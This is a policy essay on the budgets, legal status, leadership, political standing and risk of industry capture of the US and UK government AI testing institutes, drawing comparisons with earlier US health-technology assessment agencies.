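Both governments announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. President Joe Biden's administration put the American one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 President Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

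The American center signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified tests of whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives it the job of assessing foreign models for security flaws and hidden malicious behavior.

The center is small and has had trouble keeping a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the center still had no permanent leader.

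Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them. The American center's budget is about one-eighth of the institute's, according to ABC News, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million, or £60 million, a year. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money is spread over three years, it would raise the yearly budget by about two-thirds.

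### Law and money

Biden's officials set up the American AI safety institute by executive action, and British ministers created theirs without an act of Parliament. Congress created the National Center and AHCPR by law, so the AI institutes started out weaker in this respect.

Congress may fix this for the American center. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the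 bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Even if Obernolte's bill becomes law, it will not give the AI center any money, and the National Center closed even though Congress had just renewed its authorization. For 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the AI center, half of what the bill would allow. That is about the same as the National Center's budget, which averaged $2.6 million a year, or roughly $10 million in today's dollars. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

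Cutting a budget this small would save very little, but hardly anyone would notice the cut. Appropriations also don't protect an agency from an administration that does not want to spend the money, as has happened at AHRQ since 2025.

A hostile legislator has much less chance of removing the British institute's money from a spending bill, because a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and writes the budget itself. But if the prime minister or the finance minister turned against the institute, little would stop them from shrinking it or merging it with something else.

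Neither office has a trust fund like the one that pays for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. The British institute has generous extra funding, but a later budget could cut it.

### Who acts on the findings?

ABC News contrasts AI testing with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The American AI center has no such power over AI companies. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but the company decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

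Like AI safety institutes, the health agencies could not ban anything, but HCFA needed advice like the National Center's to decide what Medicare would pay for. No American official has to make a similar decision about each new AI model.

That may be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the center as part of the administration's framework for testing the most advanced systems before release. But when Trump asked companies in September 2026 to join a voluntary safety pact, he called for "tremendous self-policing," and his administration has not explained how it will check what they do. If officials come to rely on the center's tests, they will have a reason to defend the center, but companies will also have more to fear from the results.

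Companies could already lose money if they took a bad result seriously. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $50 million a week, but the center finds that the model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen. Spending four weeks fixing it would delay $200 million in sales, 20 times the center's yearly budget, and some customers may go to a competitor for good. An unfavorable finding could also help the company's opponents in court. But as long as the company can ignore or keep quiet about a result, it has much less to fear than a surgeon whose operation Medicare might refuse to cover.

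Findings about foreign models are politically safer. The center's page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A Chinese developer has no representative in Congress, and its American competitors gain if customers avoid its products.

### Friends and rivals

The American AI center has several organized supporters, which the National Center largely lacked. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. When the administration kept the center open under a new name in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the decision. In the group's response, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credited the decision to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public.

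AI companies have reasons to support the center. A voluntary test by government experts can reassure customers, and officials may know things about weapons or hackers that a company does not. A single federal tester could also be more convenient than 50 state regulators. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader bill that would write the center into law and override many state AI laws.

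This support may depend on cooperation with the center remaining voluntary. Device makers disliked some of the National Center's jobs much more than others, and AI companies might likewise be much less friendly toward a center that could block a release.

The center's main rivals are in the White House. In October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,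 responsible for coordinating federal AI policy.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the AI center's staff were already informally reporting to a White House office. Some people outside the government thought this could bring the center more attention and money, which is reasonable, since neglect from above had hurt the National Center. But NIH only wanted the National Center not to interfere with it, while the White House wants to run the AI center's work and could take it over while leaving the center formally open.

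The British institute has easier access to the top of its government. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and his office published the letter the next day, November 30. The institute's work could eventually overlap with that of Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, although there is no sign of a dispute yet.

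### Is either institute tied to one party?

AHCPR's work on Bill Clinton's health plan made Republicans distrust it. The American AI institute could easily have had the same problem, because the Biden administration created it and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The institute was left out of the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris a few weeks later, and its staff expected changes, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

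Trump's officials kept the office, though, and a Republican-led committee later voted unanimously to make it permanent. Republican support matters because Republican allies helped AHCPR survive in 1995. But the committee's vote is weak evidence of how members would vote if the office were seriously threatened, since AHCPR also began with little opposition.

The British institute has survived a change of governing party. A Conservative government created it, and the Labour governments since 2024 have kept it and increased its funding.

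### Could the companies capture the institutes?

An institute can avoid abolition and still fail if the industry captures it. Capture can even protect an institute from abolition, because the industry then has a reason to defend its budget. OpenAI's support for the American center is consistent with capture, but also with an honest desire for competent testing.

The institutes depend on AI companies more than the health agencies depended on doctors or device makers. AHCPR's back pain panel could read thousands of published articles without surgeons' permission, but an AI institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release, but the agreements were voluntary. Officials may hesitate to publish something that would embarrass a company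 if the company can end its agreement.

There is no documented case of either institute softening a finding to keep its access. Late in 2024 the two institutes jointly published results from pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, which shows that voluntary access can produce public information. Testing GLM-5.2 did not require access from its maker, Z.ai, because the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone could download and test them. The center can therefore criticize a model like this without risking a relationship with its maker.

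In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. That could explain why the reports stopped, but the center had also just lost its director, and some results may be too sensitive to publish. ABC News goes a little too far in reporting that the center has stopped publishing its research, since NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what a person can do. That guidance is useful for running tests, but the public cannot learn from it which models failed them.

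Staff also move between the institutes and the companies. Paul Christiano had led research at OpenAI before he became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving the government in 2025. Officials who hope for a well-paid job in the industry may be reluctant to antagonize it, but these moves don't show that anyone's judgment suffered. Former employees can be a company's harshest critics, and the people who best understand advanced models have mostly worked for companies that build them, much as the people who best understand spinal fusion are surgeons.

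Money is a smaller problem so far, because taxpayers fund both institutes. But Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in resources from OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the companies provide the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's initial resources will come from firms whose models the government tests. The government has not described the lab as part of the AI Security Institute, and the lab will look for dangerous pathogens, not judge its donors' products. Still, ministers would find it harder to offend companies that another of their security programs depends on.

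The American center is supposed to find faults in American models and also to protect their makers abroad. NIST calls it the "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and tells it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The AI center is not a regulator, so the conflict is milder, but a published finding that an American model is dangerous could give a foreign government an argument for restricting it.

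Some rules limit officials' conflicts of interest. US criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests unless they have a waiver or an exemption. Senior British civil servants may need permission to take certain jobs outside government. These rules deal fairly well with conflicts created by shares and job offers, but not with those created by old loyalties or a vague hope of future work. Public comment on testing methods lets outsiders object to a weak test. A legal right to examine models would help more, because officials would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to do their job. Regular publication of results would also help, because a sudden gap would be easy to see.

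### What did the 2025 renamings mean?

Britain renamed its institute first, in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security". He announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance had told other governments that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Critics could reasonably suspect that Britain was trying to please Washington, although governments usually need more than three days to plan such a change.

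The American renaming followed in June. Several details support the view that the administration was narrowing the office's job under political pressure. An early draft called it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but the final name left out "safety". Its new instructions were to focus on "demonstrable" risks, which could discourage work on dangers that tests cannot yet show. The week before the renaming, Lutnick had promised that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

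On the other reading, both governments made a sensible choice about priorities. An office with $10 million cannot study every harm from AI, and weapons and cyberattacks are among the worst. Officials can also test for them more objectively than for political bias. The draft announcement that Axios described gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay where it was. MacKenzie saw the change as continuing the institute's core mission. Lutnick's promise did not reduce the institute's powers, because it had never been a regulator.

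The second reading fits the testing work better in both countries. AHCPR likewise lost "policy" from its name in 1999 but kept most of its research. But a focus on security does not explain why the American center was told to fight foreign regulation. That instruction is the best evidence that the administration wanted to make the office more useful to industry. The renaming in 2026 is very weak evidence by comparison, because Trump's order applied to every federal department.

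### Where the comparison fails

The AI institutes are less threatening to companies than the health agencies were, because they do not advise anyone on what to pay for and a bad test result has no automatic effect on sales. That may change. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the British institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. If Parliament or Congress required companies to pass a government test before releasing a model, the testers would have much more influence and probably many more enemies.

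National security also gives the institutes support that no health agency had. EconoTimes counted £621 million of specific spending in Britain's October package, and about two-thirds of it, £415 million, went to four security programs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented protection from threats alongside help for British AI firms, so ministers did not have to choose between safety and growth. In Washington, NIST expects the center to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Members of Congress who dislike regulation may still want the government to know whether a Chinese model contains a back door.

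But officials who value the tests may not care whether an independent office runs them or whether the public sees the results. The intelligence agencies could take over the most important work and classify it. The government would still get the results, but customers and outside researchers would know less than before. Something similar happened on a small scale in 1981, when the job of advising Medicare moved to a less visible and less independent office.

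AI safety institutes would also face different opponents. Surgeons live and vote all over the country, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. These companies have fewer employees who could write to legislators as constituents, but they have far more money than a society of spine surgeons, and a small group can organize more easily. They also compete with one another, so some may welcome a test that embarrasses a rival.

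The most important difference is probably that a single AI company can seriously weaken an institute without going to Congress. When Sofamor Danek declined to take part in AHCPR's work on back pain, the panel continued without it. If a leading AI developer stopped sharing its unreleased models, an institute could keep its budget and staff but be unable to test some of the most important systems.
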